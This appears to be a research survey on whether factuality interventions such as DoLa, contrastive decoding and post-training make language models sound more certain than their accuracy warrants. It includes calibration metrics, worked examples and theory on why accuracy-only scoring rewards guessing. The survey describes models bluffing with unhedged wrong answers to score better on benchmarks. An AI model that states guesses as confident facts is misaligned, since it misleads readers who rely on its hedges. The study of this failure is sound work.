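# Do factuality interventions make language models sound more certain than they should?

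## What it means for a model to be factual, calibrated and openly uncertain

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. This procedure doesn't check whether the finished sentence is true. Models therefore state falsehoods, especially about topics that their training text barely covers.

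Researchers have built many factuality interventions, which are changes to a model's decoding, internal activations, context or weights meant to make it state fewer of these falsehoods. They usually test an intervention by counting how many questions the model gets right afterwards, which doesn't measure how the model words its wrong answers. An intervention could raise this count and also remove the "I think" and "I don't know" that used to warn readers of a likely mistake, which would leave fewer errors but make them harder to spot.

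### One question, four replies

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions with a single correct answer each. One question asks which American television station first aired the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. Few people know that the answer is KVOS-TV, and a model may well not know it either. The table shows the grade that each of four possible replies would get on SimpleQA, and its place in a ranking of outcomes from the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave.

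| Reply | SimpleQA grade | Place in the Model Spec's ranking (1 is best, 5 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| "KVOS-TV." | correct | 1 |
| "I don't know." | not attempted | 3 |
| "I think it was KING-TV." | incorrect | 4 |
| "KING-TV." | incorrect | 5 |

(Second place goes to a right answer with a hedge.)

SimpleQA marks both wrong replies as incorrect, because it counts any answer that contradicts the reference as incorrect, even if the answer is hedged. But the hedge matters to readers, because "I think it was KING-TV" gives them a reason to look it up. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who reads a model-written report on a patient. A false diagnosis stated with certainty leads the doctor to treat the wrong illness, while a report that gives condition A a 60% chance and names the alternatives could help the doctor make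 a better decision.

The reply "KING-TV" is an unmarked error, meaning a wrong answer given without a hedge. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) would use the word "hallucination" only for such errors, whereas older usage covers any error.

A hedge is wording that gives an answer and marks it as uncertain, such as "possibly" or "I think". Abstention means declining to give an answer. The two overlap in practice. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, counts expressions of uncertainty as a form of abstention, and has a category of "partial abstention" for replies like "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be...". It works well enough to count a reply as a hedge if it gives the reader a candidate answer.

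When a model is unsure, it can hedge its answer or abstain. Band and colleagues regard abstention as a loss, since it leaves the reader with no plausible claims. OpenAI ranks abstention above a hedged wrong answer but below a hedged right one. These positions conflict less than they seem to. The model has to reply before anyone has checked its guess, so the better choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right, and the model has to rely heavily on its own confidence to judge that.

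### Three things an intervention could damage

Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to the words of its own answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compute it as a geometric mean:

$$\bar{p} = \sqrt[T]{p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdots p_T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_T$ are the probabilities the model gave to each token, given the question and the preceding tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole sequence has probability 0.36, and the geometric mean is about 0.71. Using the geometric mean keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. Consistency is a cruder estimate of internal confidence that doesn't require these probabilities. It is the share of samples that agree with an answer when the model is asked the same question many times. Wei and colleagues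 asked each question 100 times.

A model's stated confidence is the degree of certainty readers would take from its wording, or from a percentage if it gives one. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used psycholinguistic research to match phrases with probabilities: "possible" for 40 to 55%, "likely" for 55 to 70%, and "certain" for anything above 90%. Wording is faithful when its certainty matches the model's internal confidence, even if the answer is wrong.

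So an intervention could damage the calibration of token confidence, the hedging in the wording, or the model's readiness to abstain. Any of these can change without the other two changing.

A model's token confidence can change without changing the text it writes. In temperature scaling, a programmer divides the raw scores for all tokens by the same positive constant before the model turns them into probabilities. This raises or lowers the probabilities but doesn't change which token scores highest, so a model that always picks the top token will write exactly the same text as before, including any hedges and refusals.

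Training can change how much a model hedges while barely changing its answers. Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of several thousand questions, measured how far the samples agreed, added a hedge to each answer to match that level of agreement, and fine-tuned the model on the result. One of their models, OLMo2 13B, answered 23.6% of the questions in a trivia test correctly before this training and 21.9% after it. The mix of distinct answers it gave to each question barely shifted. The experiment only added hedges, but training can presumably remove them with just as little effect on the answers.

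Models also have some internal components specific to abstention. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, comparing the scores of the best token for beginning an answer and the best token for beginning a refusal such as "I don't know". On average, the answer token scored at least as high as the refusal token for 27% of the unanswerable questions, even though the models' internal states contained signs that no answer was available. The researchers then trained a small classifier to read the components involved and decide whether the model should answer, without changing the model's stored knowledge. The classifier's decisions were right more often than the model's own by 12.2 percentage points, and it cut needless refusals by a factor of 2.5.

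The three can still be related. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that four models' stated confidence and token confidence each helped predict when they would abstain, and that neither made the other redundant. Stated confidence was less accurate, though the comparison favoured token confidence, which had gone through a separate correction step. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, conclude that such signals are "not interchangeable" and that any evaluation should name the one it tests. A study that finds token confidence intact after a factuality intervention has therefore not shown that the model's hedges survived.

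### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives at 70% confidence, about 70% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

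$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, though the score depends somewhat on where the evaluator sets the bin boundaries. A larger problem is that a model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence is useless for telling a good answer from a bad one. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time.

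The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Suppose a model believes an answer is correct with probability $q$ but reports $p$. Its expected score is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$. The derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, which is zero only at $p=q$, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into parts for calibration, resolution and uncertainty. ECE does not measure resolution, which is how much accuracy differs between confident and doubtful answers.

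AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ties count as half a win, as *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) spells out. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can become badly overconfident without changing its AUROC if every confidence rises and the order stays the same.

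In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and passes on the remaining questions, for example to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for selective prediction to work. If a model gave all its right answers a confidence of 0.2 and all its wrong ones 0.1, it would be severely underconfident, but a threshold of 0.15 would still separate them perfectly. Real models separate right answers from wrong ones much less well. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers.

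When the model itself declines to answer some questions, the corresponding measure is attempt accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct.

### A hundred questions, before and after

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its wording matches its token confidence. It answers 60 of them without hedging, at 90% confidence, and gets 54 right. It hedges on the other 40, at 40% confidence, and gets 16 right. After a factuality intervention, it answers all 100 without hedging, at 90% confidence, and gets 76 right.

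| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 76% |
| All errors | 30 | 24 |
| Unmarked errors | 6 | 24 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.14 |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Error rate among answers with at least 80% confidence | 10% | 24% |

Before the intervention, confidence equals accuracy in both groups (54 of 60 is 90%, 16 of 40 is 40%), so ECE is zero. Afterwards there is a single group with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.76, so ECE is 0.14. To calculate AUROC before the intervention, we compare each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, and 708 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79. After the intervention every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

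This intervention is a success on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. But a reader who trusts unhedged answers and checks hedged ones now meets four times as many errors without warning. Lowering the second model's stated confidence would not fully repair the damage. If it reported 76% on every answer, ECE would return to zero and the Brier score would improve to 0.182, still worse than the original 0.150. AUROC would stay at 0.50, because the model's confidence no longer shows which answers are shaky.

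These invented numbers show that accuracy can rise while every other measure in the table, except the total number of errors, gets worse. They do not show whether real methods behave this way.

### What the interventions change

Yona and colleagues divide the methods into those that act during training and those that act while the model is writing. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey, add several that bring in outside information. The main families are:

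- Decoding methods change how the system picks the next token; one of them, DoLa, contrasts the predictions of different layers of the network.
- Activation steering shifts the network's internal activations as it writes, in a direction that researchers have linked to true statements.
- Retrieval fetches relevant documents and places them in the model's context.
- Self-checking has the model review a draft for contradictions and revise it, and fact-checking systems compare the draft with outside sources.
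- Model editing rewrites the particular weights behind a wrong fact.
- Fine-tuning continues the model's training with verified text, with pairs of better and worse answers, or with a reward for correct ones.

Some methods work on uncertainty directly, by rescaling the model's probabilities or training it to decline questions it would probably get wrong. There is no reason to expect all factuality interventions to have the same side effect. For instance, a model that has just retrieved the right page should sound more certain than before.

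Much of the evidence concerns post-training as a whole, which is broader than any one of these methods. A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in stages: supervised fine-tuning on example replies, preference optimisation on pairs of replies where one is better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well. Developers do this partly to improve accuracy, but also to make the model follow instructions, keep to a format and refuse harmful requests. If an assistant is more overconfident than its base model, training for any of these aims could be the cause. Comparing the two models is therefore relevant to factuality interventions but does not test one.

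### The claim to test

We can test whether factuality interventions make models sound too certain by comparing the same model with and without an intervention on a fixed set of questions. They do if an intervention that raises the model's accuracy also raises its number of unmarked errors or pushes its confidence further above its accuracy.

The count of unmarked errors rises both when a model drops the hedge from a wrong answer and when it replaces an "I don't know" with a flat wrong guess. A simple count of hedges is less useful because it can fall even when the model's added certainty is justified. Suppose the intervention in the example had corrected six of the hedged errors, and the model had dropped the hedge on those six answers only. Hedged answers would fall from 40 to 34 and accuracy would reach the same 76%, but there would still be six unmarked errors. The share of errors that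 carry no hedge would nevertheless rise, from 6 in 30 to 6 in 24, so the number of unmarked errors per hundred questions is a safer guide than the share.

Evidence for the claim would be more unmarked errors on the same questions, a higher ECE with confidence above accuracy, or a drop in AUROC. The drop in AUROC would be the most worrying, because later rescaling cannot undo it. Evidence against the claim would be an intervention that raises accuracy without increasing unmarked errors or weakening the match between confidence and accuracy. Abstention also matters here, because a model that refuses more questions will make fewer errors of every kind without having learned anything. Yona and colleagues argue that many reported reductions in hallucination amount to little more than this, and they ask for proof that a method gives more right answers at the same error rate.

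Few published results allow these comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave scores on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none reported calibration.

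## What the theory says about guessing, hallucination and calibration

Most capability tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring helps explain why assistants still bluff. In April 2026 *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the argument and adds an experiment.

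### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right. Guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. The proof holds whatever the model believes about the answer. Some reply must be right, and there are finitely many plausible replies, so at least one has a positive chance of scoring. Even for a stranger's birthday, a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where even a blind guess beats abstaining. On open questions, the model needs at least some idea of the answer for guessing to be better.

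The 2026 version gives an example from SimpleQA, using two small OpenAI models from 2025:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also makes nearly four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini in accuracy, which got 20.2% right under the same instruction. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate rose by 55.9, or nearly ten new errors for each new right answer.

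This argument is about abstention. It doesn't explain why a model would drop its hedges, because a grader that ignores hedges neither rewards nor punishes the words "I think". Graders who prefer confident prose are more likely to make a model drop them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human annotators often have this preference, and that reward models trained on their ratings learn the same bias.

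### A penalty that makes abstention worthwhile

Now let a wrong answer cost $L$ points, while a right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is above zero only if $p > L/(1+L)$. To make a model break even at a chosen threshold $t$, set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9.

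The model in the earlier example gets 54 of 60 questions right at 90% confidence and 16 of 40 right at 40% confidence. It could answer all 100 questions, or answer only the 60 at 90% confidence and abstain on the rest.

| Threshold | Penalty | Score if it answers all 100 | Score if it answers only the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 48 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 0 |

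With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing on the last 40 questions adds 16 points to the expected score. With a penalty of 1, guessing on them lowers it. With a penalty of 9, even the confident answers only break even, because their 90% confidence exactly equals the threshold for answering.

Some human exams have long used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues propose printing the penalty in the question itself, which the 2026 version calls an "open rubric". A model that answers when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold, and abstains otherwise, is "behaviourally calibrated" if it does so at every threshold. (The 2025 preprint has two slips here. It gives 2 as the penalty for a threshold of 0.75, and its definition of behavioural calibration has the model abstain when its confidence is above the threshold.)

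A single penalty doesn't reward finer distinctions. At a threshold of 0.5, an answer with a 55% chance of being right and one with a 99% chance both earn one point if they are right, however the model words them. Testing at many thresholds does better. It is easiest to see this with an equivalent version of the scoring, in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. Suppose a model believes its answer is right with probability $q$ but behaves as if the probability were $c$, so it answers whenever $t < c$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its expected score is

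$$\int_0^c q\,dt + \int_c^1 t\,dt = qc + \frac{1-c^2}{2}.$$

The derivative with respect to $c$ is $q - c$, so the model does best when $c = q$, which means acting on its true belief. Apart from its scale and a term that doesn't depend on $c$, the score is the Brier score with the sign reversed. Enough different penalties therefore add up to a proper scoring rule.

The experiment in the 2026 version shows how ordinary scoring can penalize a factuality intervention. Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its own two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut errors from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who chose methods by accuracy would have rejected this one.

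When the question included the rubric, the method beat the unaided model at every penalty. At a penalty of zero the method was slightly different, because the model picked the better of its two answers and did not abstain. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unaided models answered too often, even though they had been told the penalty for a mistake. They scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering nothing.

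### Facts that appear once in the training text

Base models state falsehoods before anyone has graded their answers, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model that imitates its training text well enough must state falsehoods at some minimum rate. Their theorem is about arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from a rule. Its main assumptions are these:

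- The world doesn't change, and the training documents are independent samples of its text.
- Each document states at most one such fact, and none contains an error.
- The model writes without a prompt.
- False statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and have the same expected frequency in real text.

In this theorem, a generator is calibrated if, on average, the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability.

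Suppose half of the training documents report a lunch that no other document mentions. By a classic estimate due to Good and Turing, about half of all future lunch reports will also be new. A calibrated generator must then devote about half of its output, or more, to lunches it has never seen. It can't tell which of them happened, and almost all conceivable lunches didn't, so almost all of this output is false. With probability at least 99%, the theorem gives

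$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$. For a million documents, an $\widehat{MF}$ of 0.5 and ten million possible falsehoods per fact, a perfectly calibrated generator must hallucinate at least 49% of the time. If its miscalibration is 0.3, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 19%. At 0.5 the theorem guarantees nothing.

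Messier training data would probably make the model do worse, so most of the idealisations are harmless. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is more restrictive, although Kalai and Vempala also prove a version of the theorem that loosens it. The assumption fails wherever there is a pattern to learn, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala also doubt that the theorem explains invented references, since most publications are mentioned in several places. They attribute those to other causes, such as models with too little capacity.

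In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that receive prompts, and to training text that includes "I don't know". Their proof uses the model as a classifier that labels a reply valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an equal mix of valid replies and random errors, minus a term for miscalibration and a term that is small when wrong replies far outnumber valid ones. No classifier can pick out the birthday of a person missing from the training text. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve this, because a model that imitates the text well says it only as often as it appears there.

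Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model can't avoid falsehoods simply by being badly calibrated. They drop the assumption of calibration but still assume that facts are rare and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If there are at most $K$ facts and $|U|$ unseen statements, any particular unseen statement is true with probability at most $K/|U|$, which is tiny. A model that ever produces an unseen statement will therefore almost certainly produce false ones. In this setting, a model can be sure of avoiding falsehoods only if it never goes beyond the training text, though it could safely repeat an "I don't know" from that text. The setting has no feedback about which outputs are true, and Das and Srivastava accept that such feedback could reduce falsehoods in a model that does say new things.

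### Two meanings of calibration

In these theorems, a model is calibrated if it generates statements at roughly the rate they occur in real text. This differs from calibration in the sense used so far, which concerns the confidence attached to an answer, and a model can have either kind without the other.

Someone asks a model for the birthdays of 365 strangers it knows nothing about, in a hypothetical world where written answers to such questions always give a date.

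| What the model does | Average number of falsehoods | Does its text match real text? | Does its confidence match its accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a random date and reports 1/365 confidence if asked | 364 | yes | yes |
| Says "I don't know", and gives any date 1/365 if pressed | 0 | no | yes |
| Picks a random date and reports 90% confidence if asked | 364 | yes | no |

An intervention that stops the falsehoods has to move the model from the first row to the second. The model's output then no longer matches real text, because people who write about birthdays don't usually say that they don't know them. The model's confidence about particular dates doesn't have to change. The 2026 version's claim that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated" is right about the text they generate, but it doesn't justify overconfidence.

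Accurate confidence doesn't prevent falsehoods either. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence, so its calibration error is zero.

Researchers sometimes conflate the two meanings of calibration. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's 2023 graphs of GPT-4, whose calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, and present the decline as suggested by their model. They note that the graphs come from a multiple-choice test, which measures confidence in answers, but their theorem doesn't establish whether that kind of calibration must get worse. According to the summary of Vempala's talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, post-training destroys calibration by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error. The proof shows only that such scoring discourages abstention. A model that never abstains could still accurately report a confidence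 of 1/365 when it guesses a birthday.

### Objections and replies

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive argument. According to the paper, a model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and abstaining, so incentives can change only the style of what it writes. But the guessing argument doesn't depend on the model deliberating. Training raises the probability of replies that score well, and "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other. GPT-5-mini's rate of non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when researchers changed the scoring rules described to it. They changed an instruction, not a training reward, but the result shows that the same model can abstain or answer depending on what it is told about the scoring.

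Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate, which bad scoring increases. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, returns "I don't know" for everything else, and so never hallucinates. I think both sides have a point, because the limits on a model's knowledge are real but don't force it to make claims beyond that knowledge. Better search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

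It is still unclear how much bluffing comes from incentives and how much from ignorance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper names both causes but doesn't separate them empirically. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model has about equally little information in both cases, but the honest reply is different.

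The penalty has practical problems too. The 2026 version acknowledges that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that abstains well when given an explicit rubric could still guess when unsure in ordinary use. Training on penalties can also fail, as the title of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns. If a model abstains in every sampled reply to a question, all the replies earn the same score, so it has no difference in reward to learn from.

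### Which objectives force a trade-off

Under the theorem's assumptions, training a model to match text forces it to state falsehoods. Scoring by accuracy alone discourages models from abstaining and can inflate their token confidence. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. A model that samples answers with these probabilities is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, while one that always says A is right 60% of the time. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, which leaves token confidence up to 40 points above accuracy.

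A decoding rule that always picks the more probable answer would also gain the extra 8 points of accuracy, while leaving the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. Even the model with inflated token confidence could learn to write "probably A", since the reward doesn't penalize it.

Under a proper scoring rule, factuality and calibration don't conflict, because learning more facts and reporting confidence honestly both improve the expected score. Theory therefore predicts a trade-off for some objectives, but not every factuality intervention has to cause one. If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, abstaining to avoid errors will still make it lose some right answers, as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

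## Experiments on decoding and activation steering

Decoding methods and activation steering leave a model's weights unchanged, so researchers can compare the same model's answers to the same questions with and without the method to see whether higher accuracy comes with fewer hedges or refusals. Most of the experiments that made these methods well known date from 2023 and used LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released that year. Those models are now outdated, but some of the experiments are still useful because they counted how often a model declined to answer, which several later tests did not.

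### How contrastive decoding and DoLa choose words

Contrastive decoding compares a strong language model with a weak one. Its inventors wanted more fluent and coherent text, and other researchers later used it to reduce falsehoods. It chooses each token in four steps:

1. Both models compute a probability for every possible next token.
2. The procedure discards tokens that the strong model considers implausible, for instance those with less than a tenth of the probability of its top choice.
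3. For each remaining token, it subtracts the weak model's log probability from the strong model's.
4. It turns these differences back into probabilities and picks the next token from them.

Whatever the two models have in common cancels out, so the procedure favours tokens that are much more probable under the strong model than under the weak one.

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, achieved something similar with a single model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction from any of them. At each step, DoLa finds the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, and subtracts its log probabilities from the final ones. Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing probabilities, so for the tokens that survive the cut-off,

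$$\hat{p}(x) \;\propto\; \frac{q_{\text{final}}(x)}{q_{\text{early}}(x)}.$$

Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington State. The wrong answer, Seattle, has about the same probability in every layer, while the right answer, Olympia, becomes more probable in the later ones. The numbers below are invented, and they cover a case where no other word passes the cut-off.

| Next word | Early layer | Final layer | Ratio | Probability under DoLa |
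|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Olympia | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.75 |

DoLa corrects the answer here, but it also changes the token confidence. The 0.75 reflects how much Olympia's probability grew between the two layers compared with Seattle's. The calculation doesn't tie this number to the chance that Olympia is right, so we have no reason to expect such probabilities to be calibrated.

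### Refusals on TruthfulQA

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The prompt lets models decline by answering "I have no comment", which the benchmark counts as truthful. A model can therefore raise its truthfulness score by declining more often.

The first two columns of percentages below come from the paper. The other percentages follow from these, assuming that the grader marked every refusal as truthful and that every other reply was an attempt to answer.

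| LLaMA model and decoding | Truthful | "I have no comment" | Right answers | False answers | Attempt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary | 30.4 | 2.9 | 27.5 | 69.6 | 28 |
| 7B, DoLa | 42.1 | 0.6 | 41.5 | 57.9 | 42 |
| 13B, ordinary | 38.8 | 6.7 | 32.1 | 61.2 | 34 |
| 13B, contrastive | 55.3 | 20.3 | 35.0 | 44.7 | 44 |
| 13B, DoLa | 48.8 | 2.1 | 46.7 | 51.2 | 48 |
| 33B, ordinary | 62.5 | 38.1 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 39 |
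| 33B, contrastive | 81.5 | 62.7 | 18.8 | 18.5 | 50 |
| 33B, DoLa | 56.4 | 8.2 | 48.2 | 43.6 | 53 |
| 65B, ordinary | 50.2 | 19.1 | 31.1 | 49.8 | 38 |
| 65B, contrastive | 75.0 | 44.6 | 30.4 | 25.0 | 55 |
| 65B, DoLa | 54.3 | 4.8 | 49.5 | 45.7 | 52 |

(The paper's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness can't settle which method is best. Its values for contrastive decoding equal the product of the two average scores, while its values for ordinary decoding and DoLa do not, so the calculations seem to differ.)

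DoLa nearly doubled the share of correct answers on LLaMA-33B, but it also replaced most of the refusals with answers, and false answers rose by 6.1 points. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the model had no comment with ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it falsely said, without hedging, that red shoes make it harder to hide. The paper doesn't count hedges, so some of the other false answers may have been hedged.

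The 33B model is the exception, though. DoLa also reduced refusals at the other three sizes, but there it reduced false answers too, by 4 to 12 points.

Whether DoLa improved the 33B model depends on how heavily false answers are penalized. Under the earlier scoring, with a penalty of $L$ points for a false answer, ordinary decoding scores $24.4 - 37.5L$ per hundred questions and DoLa scores $48.2 - 43.6L$. DoLa scores higher when $L$ is below about 3.9, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 80%. Contrastive decoding gave fewer right answers than either, but it scores higher than DoLa when $L$ is above about 1.2.

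Contrastive decoding increases refusals, while DoLa, a similar method, reduces them. In the contrastive decoding experiment, the weak model, LLaMA-7B, declined only 2.9% of questions on its own, while the strong model, LLaMA-33B, declined 38.1%. Subtracting the weak model's predictions therefore amplified the strong model's tendency to refuse. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger model was simply better at following the prompt, which mentioned the refusal phrase. They also noticed that the later layers barely change the model's predictions for words copied from the question. If the model also settles early on a refusal phrase from the prompt, DoLa will do little to boost that phrase, because it favors words whose probability grows in the later layers. This may explain why DoLa reduces refusals, but nobody seems to have tested it.

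A repetition penalty may also explain why DoLa produced fewer refusals. DoLa tended to repeat itself, so the researchers added a penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In the Hugging Face software they used, the penalty covers the prompt by default, which would make every word of "I have no comment" less likely because those words appear there. Cutting a token's raw score from 6 to 5 reduces its odds against an unpenalised token by a factor of about 2.7. The researchers varied the penalty only on two reasoning tests, StrategyQA and GSM8K, so its effect on refusals is unknown. Refusals rose under contrastive decoding, so the effect can't be overwhelming if that method ran with the same penalty, as the paper's description suggests. Rerunning DoLa on TruthfulQA without the penalty would show whether it reduced refusals.

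### DoLa on later models

DoLa's original gains mostly failed to carry over to other models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on multiple-choice questions, using ten models from seven families with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They tuned DoLa's settings for each model. On TruthfulQA, accuracy at picking the single right option rose from 26% to 32% for LLaMA-7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. It didn't rise for any of the other eight models, and for Qwen 2 72B it fell from 44% to 39%.

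They also found that Chuang and colleagues had skipped the last step, which turns DoLa's scores back into probabilities, because skipping it gave better results on the multiple-choice questions. But summing raw scores over an answer can favour or penalise it for its length. With the step restored, DoLa raised the share of probability that LLaMA-7B gave to true answers from 41% to 52%, rather than to 64%. This correction doesn't affect the refusal figures, which come from written answers.

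Da Silva and colleagues think that DoLa rests on a wrong assumption about how models recall facts. In the models they examined, right and wrong answers became more probable at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with an earlier one does little to identify the true answer. They left out the version of TruthfulQA in which models write their own answers, because OpenAI no longer offered the grading models it needed. Their results therefore don't show whether DoLa still removes refusals from models whose accuracy it doesn't improve.

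*Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) provides the best evidence about confidence. The researchers compared decoding methods on three chat models using entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. They also tested whether uncertainty could identify bad answers, using a ranking score where 100 is perfect and scores can fall below zero. The table gives their results for TriviaQA, a trivia test, with answers ranked by the probability of the whole answer.

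| Model | Entropy, ordinary | Entropy, DoLa | Ranking score, ordinary | Ranking score, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.13 | 0.05 | 63.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, preference-trained | 0.80 | 0.41 | 20.8 | 20.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.44 | 0.26 | 64.9 | 63.9 |

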